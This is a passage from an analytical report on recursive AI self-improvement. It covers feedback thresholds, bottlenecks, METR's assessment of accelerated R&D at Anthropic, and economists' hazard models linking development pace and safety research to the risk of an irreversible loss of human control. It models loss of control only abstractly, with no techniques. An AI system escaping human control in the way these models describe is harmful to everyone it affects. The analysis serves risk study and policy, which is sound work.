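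Progress can be slow even when *R* is above 1. If *R* is 1.2 and improvements take half a year to pass into a new system, the effect of a small improvement grows by at most 20 percent per cycle. Doubling it takes almost two years, however many researchers or chips are available, and an observer could easily mistake this for ordinary progress. The paper therefore recommends measuring, over several development cycles, how much each gain in capability helps to produce the next one and how quickly the work gets harder.

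A value below 1 can still have a large effect. In the paper's illustrative baseline without feedback, AI reaches roughly human-level general ability after 24 years and a much higher level after 96. The table shows how stronger feedback changes these times.

| Feedback | Human-level AI | Much more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 years | 96 years |
| Weak, *R* always below 1 | 21 years | 74 years |
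| Moderate, *R* slightly above 1 for a time | 13 years | 25 years |
| Very strong | 4.5 years | 4.95 years |

These dates depend on assumed values and aren't forecasts, but they show that feedback can bring a distant threshold forward by decades even if it never becomes self-amplifying. In the moderate case, *R* falls below 1 well before AI reaches human level, but the lead gained by then remains. *R* eventually falls in every scenario because each assumes a fixed limit to what current research methods can achieve, and progress gets harder as AI approaches that limit. A scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

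Several organisations can also cross the threshold together even if none would cross it alone. For example, each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories might return 0.7 units to its own research and 0.4 units to the other's, perhaps through published methods. If both improve by one unit, each then receives 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units. Measurements inside one company would miss the feedback that passes between laboratories.

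### Growth limited by the time around the loop

In the Jones equation with AI labour, any exponent above 1 leads to a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this follows from the form of the equation, and that growth can be faster than exponential without an asymptote. For example, if the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* × log *A*, *A* rises as an exponential of an exponential but remains finite at every date. Such cases are rare among smooth equations, but become normal once a model accounts for AI improving in steps, one new system at a time.

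Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of the current level. Successive generations reach 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If each generation takes six months, reaching the last of these levels takes two and a half years. If capability instead grew continuously under the same rule, it would hit a vertical asymptote after six months. In the stepwise version, capability stays finite after any finite number of generations, however much each one adds.

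An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. Generations lasting 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on would all fit into two years. Generations lasting 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on would not fit into any finite time, because their sum grows without limit. If generations shorten fast enough, even adding one unit of capability per generation leads to an asymptote. Ord concludes that shortening the generations matters more for this kind of growth than increasing the gain from each one.

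Some loops take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around a fixed model, but Ord expects these to run out of improvements quickly. Others depend on training runs or new manufacturing methods. If the time per generation cannot fall below some minimum, growth could accelerate as AI replaces slow human work, then settle at a fast exponential rate until capability approaches some other limit. For example, if each generation improves capability by 20 percent, capability grows by 20 percent a year with one generation a year, and almost ninefold with one a month.

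An asymptote is hard to identify from data. Monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent show faster-than-exponential growth, but if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability stays finite at every date. Whether there is an asymptote depends on how the loop behaves at levels nobody has yet observed. Ord therefore regards an elasticity above 1 over some range as only limited evidence of a coming explosion, and suggests that leading developers report their generation times.

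The choice of measure can also create an asymptote. A model that stopped making mistakes on one kind of task would have an infinite time horizon on it, but might still learn slowly or fail at other work. For risk, the speed of progress matters more than whether there is an asymptote. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into each year, even if the growth curve kept the same shape.

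### Bottlenecks

**Human labour.** The equation with *L* = *CA* assumes that AI can do every research task. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, with output depending on both. If the tasks have to be done in fixed proportions and people must still do 10 percent of the work, research can become at most ten times as productive, even with unlimited AI labour. The ceiling is higher if extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily this can be done, and at a value of 0.5 research can become at most a hundred times as productive.

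Automating more tasks raises this ceiling but does not supply more AI labour, because the same chips must then cover more tasks. Tadepalli therefore finds that a lasting acceleration needs AI both to become more efficient at the tasks it can do and to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. He calculates a return on research effort for each process, and both returns must exceed 1. If the return is 0.75 for automation, the remaining human tasks eventually slow progress, whether the return for efficiency is 1.25 or 3.

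Full automation is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for self-sustaining acceleration. Even with full automation, progress slows if ideas become harder to find too quickly, as on the first path in the earlier table. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but progress can still accelerate if their share shrinks fast enough. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

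**Compute.** More AI researchers may produce more ideas than developers can test. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, conclude from limited data that software progress could not cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they must. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale, but researchers already make some predictions from very small ones, and AI might improve their methods.

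Training compute could also limit the value of better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute *T* multiplied by either algorithm quality *A* or *T*, whichever is smaller. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further has no effect until developers obtain more compute. Past algorithmic progress has brought larger gains at larger scales, which supports a milder version of this limit. But developers may have found such algorithms because they expected compute to grow. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed scale.

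**Data.** Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can learn by attempting problems and having the results checked automatically. Computers can also quickly check many results in AI research. Biology often requires slower and more expensive physical experiments, so a shortage of data could hold back some dangerous capabilities while AI research kept accelerating.

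### Different thresholds of 1 and meanings of *r*

Every model above has a threshold at 1, but the thresholds apply to different quantities. The letter *r* also means different things in different papers.

| Source | Quantity that must exceed 1 | Meaning of *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Exponent on technology, 1 + *λ* − *β* | This exponent |
| Chan and colleagues | Returns to research effort, *λ*/*β* in the simple model | These returns |
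| Tadepalli | The smaller of the returns for efficiency and automation | Returns, with a subscript for each process |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Total elasticity around the feedback loops | Not used; capital *R* is research effort |
| *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* | Reproduction number, *χa*/*σ* | Research productivity without feedback |
| Jafari and colleagues | Exponent *p* on capability | Rate of reinvestment |

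The first two quantities both equal 1 when *λ* equals *β*, but otherwise they differ. On the accelerating path in the earlier table, *r* is 1.25 in Ord's sense and 2 in the sense of Chan and colleagues. Confusing them can change a forecast considerably. If returns to research effort are estimated at 1.2 and *λ* is 0.5, then *β* is about 0.42 and the exponent is about 1.08, which puts the asymptote 12 years away at the table's starting speed. Mistaking 1.2 for the exponent would put it only 5 years away.

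## Estimates of how strongly AI speeds up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9 percent, but a plausible change to a single input can put the estimate above the threshold.

### The 15 percent threshold

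The calculation multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1.

Returns to research are the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives returns of 1. The last quantity is 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold gain in efficiency, which matches the earlier figure of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. The gain in research effort per point must therefore exceed 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 15 percent.

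Gaining one ECI point takes about 17 percent more effective compute. With returns of 1, research effort must then also rise by 17 percent to keep algorithms improving at the same rate. AI can supply that increase alone only if each point makes research 17 percent more productive. The 15 percent figure is the same threshold written as a continuously compounded rate.

The returns to research are the least certain input to this threshold. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large bodies of text. Two estimates for the whole development process put the yearly gain at 3.5-fold and tenfold. Among measures of research effort, staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. Averaging these rates requires knowing how companies divide their spending among staff,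 experiments and AI assistants, which they do not publish. The table shows how the threshold changes with the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Returns to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 1.6 | 10% |
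| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, the threshold falls below 9 percent and the conclusion reverses. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The slope of 6.5 is based on better data, but it measures the effect of training compute. It may not hold for algorithmic improvements, which in the past have produced larger gains in large training runs.

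### The 9 percent estimate

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had quadrupled it by the time of Claude Opus 4.8. This works out to a compounding gain of about 9 percent per ECI point. To reach the 15 percent threshold, research effort would have had to rise about twelvefold.

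The fourfold figure is much less certain than the 16 points. It comes from a survey in which Anthropic staff estimated their own gains from Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that staff sped up by about 1.55 times, which would mean a gain of 3 percent per point. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, which would mean at most 4 percent per point.

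The estimate depends less on the starting point. METR's trial in early 2025 found that experienced software developers took 19 percent longer when they used AI. Starting from that slowdown and ending at a fourfold gain would raise the estimate from 9 to 10 percent. METR (2026) tried to measure how much the effect had changed, but a lower pay rate affected who took part, and developers running several AI agents at once could not time their tasks reliably. METR considers a larger speed-up likely but says the later trial is very weak evidence of its size.

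*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering speeds up overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the work, experiments also need compute, and some progress comes from larger training runs.

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but this increase does not establish how much AI speeds up research. In an analysis of Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) shows that it fits two very different explanations. Coding may have become at least 23 times faster while other work held researchers back, so that extra code was worth little. Or coding may have sped up much less, and each extra piece of code remained valuable.

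An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Gains of 2 percent per point over the first eight and 17 percent over the last eight would produce the same fourfold total, but the later gains would already reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so an average of 9 percent does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain without asking staff. Older studies of the trade-off between training and inference compute imply that one more ECI point is worth 15 to 30 percent more inference compute. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the gain in research effort is this figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. At 30 percent, running AI would have to take up about half of research spending for the gain to reach the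 threshold. At 15 percent, the gain would fall slightly short even if running AI took up the whole budget. No company publishes the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low. This supports their conclusion that the feedback was below the threshold, although the trade-off studies date from 2023 or earlier and cover different tasks.

### Returns to software research

Eth and Davidson estimated the returns to research in more detail in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), to find out whether software progress would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips once AI could do all AI research. In their model, progress accelerates if software efficiency has been growing faster than the research effort behind it.

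Eth and Davidson first collected measurements of how long efficiency takes to double. The compute needed for training halved about every 16 months in image recognition and every 4 to 6 months in translation. For language models, the estimate was 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14. That figure leaves out improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompting and fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model for particular uses. The cost of running language models of equal performance halved about every 3.6 months, but part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of 6 months for the efficiency of both training and running models, or a fourfold gain each year.

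They measured research effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than effort. A fourfold yearly gain in efficiency gives returns of about 1.3 if research effort triples each year, and 2 if it doubles.

However, researchers also had more compute for experiments every year. Estimates that count only people may attribute to them progress that depended on the extra compute, and so overstate the returns. This matters if the stock of chips is fixed, because the number of researchers could grow enormously while compute for experiments could not. Forethought accepts that this would slow progress but argues that more efficient algorithms would reduce the compute that experiments need.

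In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated what might happen after full automation of AI research if compute stayed constant. They repeatedly drew random values for three uncertain quantities: the initial speed-up of software progress (2 to 32 times), the returns to research (0.4 to 3.6), and how far software could still improve before reaching its limits. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would.

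Some of these ranges are guesses, especially the distance to the limits of software, which nobody has observed. Davidson and Houlden call the work speculative and say that they used evidence where they could and subjective judgement elsewhere. Wide ranges reflect the uncertainty better than single values would, but they are still guesses. The simulation spreads the returns evenly on a logarithmic scale, so 58 percent of the draws exceed 1 before it calculates anything. The 60 percent result therefore depends heavily on the chosen range, and someone who thought returns below 1 more likely would get a lower figure from the same model.

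### Whether labour can replace experiments

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying far more compute per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio.

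The baseline specification gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of about 2.6. A value above 1 means abundant AI labour could keep progress going without a matching increase in compute. The alternative specification gave a value close to zero, which would make compute a severe bottleneck.

The two specifications measure compute differently. The baseline counts all research compute, while the alternative counts the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models that this compute allows. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and a company buys 100 times as much per researcher. Under the baseline, the elasticity is 2. But if the largest models also need 100 times as much compute, each researcher can run only as many full-size experiments as before. Each of these experiments has become ten times more expensive relative to wages,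 but the number per researcher hasn't changed, so the elasticity under the alternative is 0.

The same purchases can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments reveal enough about large models. More data on purchases would not settle that question. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute their research teams get. An easier option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answer matters because, by one estimate, OpenAI spent 90 percent of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs.

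### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They had access to test scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

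The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the company's earlier estimate of 1.7 was lower because it left out newer, unreleased models. The unreleased models also help to show that the pace itself has changed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate.

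The choice of method adds more uncertainty than the confidence interval covers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analyses and is 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its capabilities, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

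METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If compute and better methods had each accounted for half of the earlier progress, and compute still contributed the same amount, methods would now have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

It is less clear how much of this speedup is due to AI. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of it. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only 20 percent without the additional help from AI. In informal polls, employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the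 same amount.

Causes other than AI's help with research probably played a large role in AI progress in late 2025. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's account of the advances behind Mythos Preview. The people who made them confirmed in interviews with Anthropic that they had no significant help from the AI models of the time. Part of the jump that looks like feedback may therefore have come from ordinary research.

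AI still mainly assists human researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as matching or outperforming skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but as much weaker at choosing goals. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on less clearly defined work. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further, and found no clear evidence of a bottleneck in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in the second finding because its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

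Outsiders can check only part of this and must rely on METR's judgement for the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, arguing that the details could show others how to go faster.

Even a confirmed doubling would not show that the acceleration sustains itself, because Anthropic has also been expanding its staff and compute. Faster progress can still matter for safety even if it does not sustain itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

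### Google DeepMind's different result

In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory credited to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

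These two statements are compatible if AI has kept progress from slowing. Suppose ideas are getting harder to find, and growth in a laboratory's index would have slowed from 10 points a year to 7 without AI. If AI keeps the rate at 10, the index shows no acceleration even though AI accounts for 3 of the 10 points. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of newer models than those in the October report. But his remark is weaker evidence because he gave no measurement.

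The difference from Anthropic may be real. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that AI speeds up Google DeepMind much less because its models are worse at coding and its staff probably use them less, though it adds that the staff may be using Anthropic's models. A small effect would also be hard to detect. If AI raised the pace by 15 to 20 percent, an index that normally gains 10 points a year would gain only 1.5 to 2 more, which a laboratory could reasonably describe as no significant change.

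Measurement could also explain some of the gap. The companies use different indices, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its later pace look faster. The figure of 1.4 for all developers is a reason not to apply Anthropic's doubling to the whole industry.

To tell these explanations apart, both companies would need to run the same tests on their released and unreleased models and report when they finished training each one. They would also need to disclose each model's training compute and how much they spent on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. Outsiders could then check whether progress had sped up more than growth in these inputs would explain.

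Measuring how much of the change AI caused would require an experiment. A company could randomly assign research teams to use either its newest model or an older one, with the same staff and compute, and compare how much they improve algorithms over several months. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so the threshold would require a difference of about 15 percent between teams using the two. Models several points apart would produce a larger difference, which would be easier to detect in a trial with few teams.

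## Models of risk by capability level and speed of development

How faster AI progress would affect risk depends on whether the danger comes mainly from the existence of capable AI systems or from the development of new ones. Several economists have built models that separate these two sources of danger. They write the risk of a permanent catastrophe, such as human extinction or an irreversible loss of control, as a function of capability and the pace of progress, or of a stand-in for capability such as technology or consumption. No such catastrophe has happened, so they had to assume the shapes of these functions.

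### Hazard rates, state risk and step risk

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 percent that the event occurs. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 percent, and each further 0.69 halves the remaining chance of survival.

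*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as humanity remains in a dangerous situation. Step risk comes with each dangerous change, however fast or slow the change is. The creation of the first superintelligent AI would be a step risk, with danger rising briefly around that event.

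AI development probably involves both risk that accumulates over time and risk that comes with each gain in capability. A model in use has new opportunities every month to act against its developers' intentions, and training a stronger model creates a system whose behaviour nobody yet knows.

### Gan's hazard equation

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models one AI company during a takeoff period like the one in *Agreements Have a Clock*, from fully automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability *F* rises from 0 to 1 between these two points. The hazard rate for an irreversible loss of human control is

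*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × *e*^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the state risk per month at a given capability, *k* is the step risk per unit of capability gained, and d*F*/d*t* is the pace of progress. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves both kinds of risk from then on. Doubling the pace doubles the monthly step risk, but the company passes through each capability level in half the time. If safety knowledge is unchanged, total step risk therefore stays the same and total state risk halves.

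The pace rises with the square root of the compute spent on capability research. If the company halves that compute, the pace falls by only 29 percent. More capable models also speed up research, and Gan assumes this effect grows tenfold over the takeoff period.

Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to put numbers into the equation. In that scenario, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that state risk and step risk contribute equally, and that three quarters of the hazard falls in the upper half of the capability range. These figures are all assumed rather than measured. Gan describes the results as what the scenario's judgments imply, and repeats the analysis with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe because other estimates are much lower.

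The capability scale is also an assumption. With the same compute, research goes about 3.2 times as fast with a model halfway along the scale as with one at the start. Gan does not link the scale to any existing test, so readers have no way to place today's models on it.

In this scenario, the monthly hazard grows about 250-fold over the takeoff period, from 0.0047 to 1.20, while the company's total compute grows only eightfold. Diminishing returns from compute to research speed do not restrain the hazard much, because better models and more compute together make progress 28 times as fast. That alone would raise the monthly hazard 28-fold, and each unit of capability gained also becomes nine times as dangerous. The upper half of the range again takes only about three months, so three quarters of the danger falls in that time.

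### What safety research buys in the scenario

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) sets the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. This implies that one month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured this productivity in such units.

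The company normally spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on serving customers. Suppose a regulator can move compute from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the takeoff period. Raising the safety share to 14.8 percent throughout reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. A better schedule, which starts with more than a third of the compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point, reduces it to 51 percent. This works better because knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the hazard, and customers lose less early on, when the company has less compute to serve them.

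If the probability at full speed is 25 percent, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent. The policy removes almost half of the cumulative hazard in both cases, although the reduction is 24 percentage points in the first and 11 in the second. The assumed starting risk therefore affects how many percentage points a policy saves, but not the share of the hazard it removes.

The split between state risk and step risk hardly matters here, because taking compute from customers doesn't change the pace of development. When Gan varies the share of state risk from 25 to 75 percent, the probability under the better schedule stays between 50.6 and 51.4 percent. The productivity of safety research and the assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period both matter far more. The table gives results for a constant safety share of 14.5 percent, with *h* and *k* held fixed.

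| Assumption | Full speed | More safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted productivity, danger ends with the takeoff period | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| State risk continues after the takeoff period | 99.98% | 99.25% |

Risk at full speed rises in the second and third rows because the company's usual safety research also becomes less effective. In the last row, state risk after the takeoff period starts at the level it had reached when that period ended. It then falls only as safety knowledge grows, so most of the hazard comes after takeoff.

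### The effect of halving the pace

A slower pace gives safety researchers more time but prolongs exposure to state risk. At full speed, state risk and step risk each contribute about 0.69 to the cumulative hazard of 1.39. If the company takes twice as long to make each gain in capability, state risk doubles to 1.39 while step risk stays at 0.69. This raises the cumulative hazard to 2.08 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 87.5 percent.

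This calculation leaves out anything that safety researchers learn in the extra time. Their work must cut the average hazard by a third to bring the total back to 1.39, and any larger cut makes the slower path safer.

Under Gan's assumptions, safety research easily reduces hazard fast enough for slower development to lower the risk. At full speed, the average unit of hazard arrives around month 16, so halving the pace delays it by about another 16 months. Slowing down would break even if safety research removed about 2.6 percent of later hazard per month, much less than the 8.3 percent that Gan assumes. At 8.3 percent, the equations give a probability of catastrophe of about 43 percent at half the pace. The benefit of slowing down therefore depends mainly on how quickly safety research reduces hazard, which nobody has measured.

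Gan also calculates the effect of a small cut in capability research at a company that already spends 14.8 percent of its compute on safety. The extra time for learning lowers the hazard more than five times as much as the longer exposure raises it. Slowing down becomes harmful only if safety research is less than about 16 percent as productive as assumed.

Diminishing returns to compute make it harder to slow the company's progress. To halve its pace at the start, the company must cut its research compute by three quarters. It must then keep reducing the share of its compute that goes to research as its total compute grows. If it only halves that share, from 50 to 25 percent, the takeoff period lasts 22 months instead of 18.

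The timing of a slowdown also matters. A year's pause at the start adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the first models carry little state risk. The knowledge gained during that pause removes 64 percent of the hazard that follows. Just before the end, state risk alone is about 0.6 a month, so even a one-month pause would carry a chance of catastrophe above 40 percent. Pausing then is dangerous unless safety researchers can make very rapid progress.

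Gan uses the same equation to examine a legal limit on the hazard itself, set at about 0.05 a month for three companies combined. Without any safety knowledge, the final models' state risk would be 57 times this limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. That would take at least 17 months at the assumed productivity, even if all compute went to safety research. If development must finish within 30 months because a rival would then catch up, no policy can meet both the deadline and the hazard limit unless safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as assumed. A regulator would have to promise a level of safety before knowing whether researchers can achieve it in time.

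### When faster development lowers total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological development usually makes long-term survival more likely. They study technology as a whole, including nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI. In their basic model, the hazard *δ* depends only on the level of technology *A*, so all risk is state risk. Total hazard is then

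*H* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*.

The pace of development is in the denominator, so faster progress means less time and less risk at every capability level. Total risk falls even though the yearly hazard may rise at first, which could make the acceleration look like a mistake to people living through it.

In this model, halting development is the worst choice because it leaves the hazard constant. A constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year gives a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 5,000. Long-term survival is possible only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough for the total hazard over time to remain finite; otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed of development.

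Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why the hazard might fall. In their extended model, it is proportional to *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the fraction of possible consumption that people don't give up for safety. In their illustration, with *α* = 1 and *β* = 2, if technology doubles and people consume only half of what they could, their consumption stays the same and the hazard halves. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they become more willing to make such sacrifices. The hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve.

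The gain from acceleration in their illustration is small. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year today, the long-run chance of survival is about 65 percent, and an immediate jump of ten years of technological progress raises it by 0.7 percentage points. The long-run chance of survival is above zero only if the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer than it does under the logarithmic utility function that economists often use.

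The argument also depends on safety technologies speeding up along with dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is *A*/(1 + *t*)², so protection improves with calendar time regardless of technology. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. In Gan's model, safety knowledge also accumulates with time, which is why slowing down can help. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether protection comes from more advanced technology or from more time to work on safety.

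Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the risk from developing new technology, which they call transition risk, as a hazard proportional to the pace of development raised to a power *ζ*. The risk per unit of progress is then proportional to the pace raised to *ζ* − 1. If *ζ* is 1, as in Gan's equation, the pace has no effect on total transition risk. If *ζ* is 2, doubling the pace doubles the total, perhaps because developers have less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the growth rate that minimises total risk may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

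In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that the safest rate of development may easily be high. This is an argument against permanent stagnation, but it does not show whether AI is now developing faster or slower than that rate.

The table shows how much the results depend on these assumptions. Every row starts from the same 75 percent probability at full speed, and only the last row includes additional learning about safety.

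| Assumed source of the hazard | Half the pace | Full speed | Twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| State risk only | 94% | 75% | 50% |
| Equal state and step risk | 87.5% | 75% | 65% |
| Step risk only, *ζ* = 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Equal state and step risk, *ζ* = 2 | 82% | 75% | 82% |
| Equal state and step risk, with Gan's safety knowledge | 43% | 75% | 87% |

Someone who observed only the outcome at full speed could not tell which row applied. Deciding whether to slow down or speed up therefore requires evidence about the separate parts of the hazard, not just an estimate of overall risk.

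### Logarithmic and bounded hazard functions

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) examines how much extinction risk a government acting for everyone should accept in exchange for very rapid economic growth. It considers a future in which AI has taken over the main decisions in the economy. In the scenario where danger mounts gradually, the hazard depends on consumption *C*, measured relative to subsistence, rather than on AI capability. Consumption is a proxy for the side effects of growth, such as pollution, new weapons and people's loss of control over their lives.

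Growiec and Prettner compare two functions that relate the yearly hazard to consumption, *C*. The logarithmic function is *ε* × log *C*, so each tenfold increase in consumption adds the same amount to the hazard. The bounded function is *m* × (1 − *e*^(−*ζ*(*C* − 1))), which levels off at a ceiling *m*. The parameter *ζ* sets how quickly the hazard approaches the ceiling, and they use 0.00005. The table shows both functions for an illustrative *ε* of 0.001 and a ceiling of 1 percent a year.

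| Consumption relative to subsistence | Logarithmic hazard per year | Bounded hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23% | less than 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.69% | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 1.15% | 0.99% |
| 10 million | 1.61% | 1.00% |

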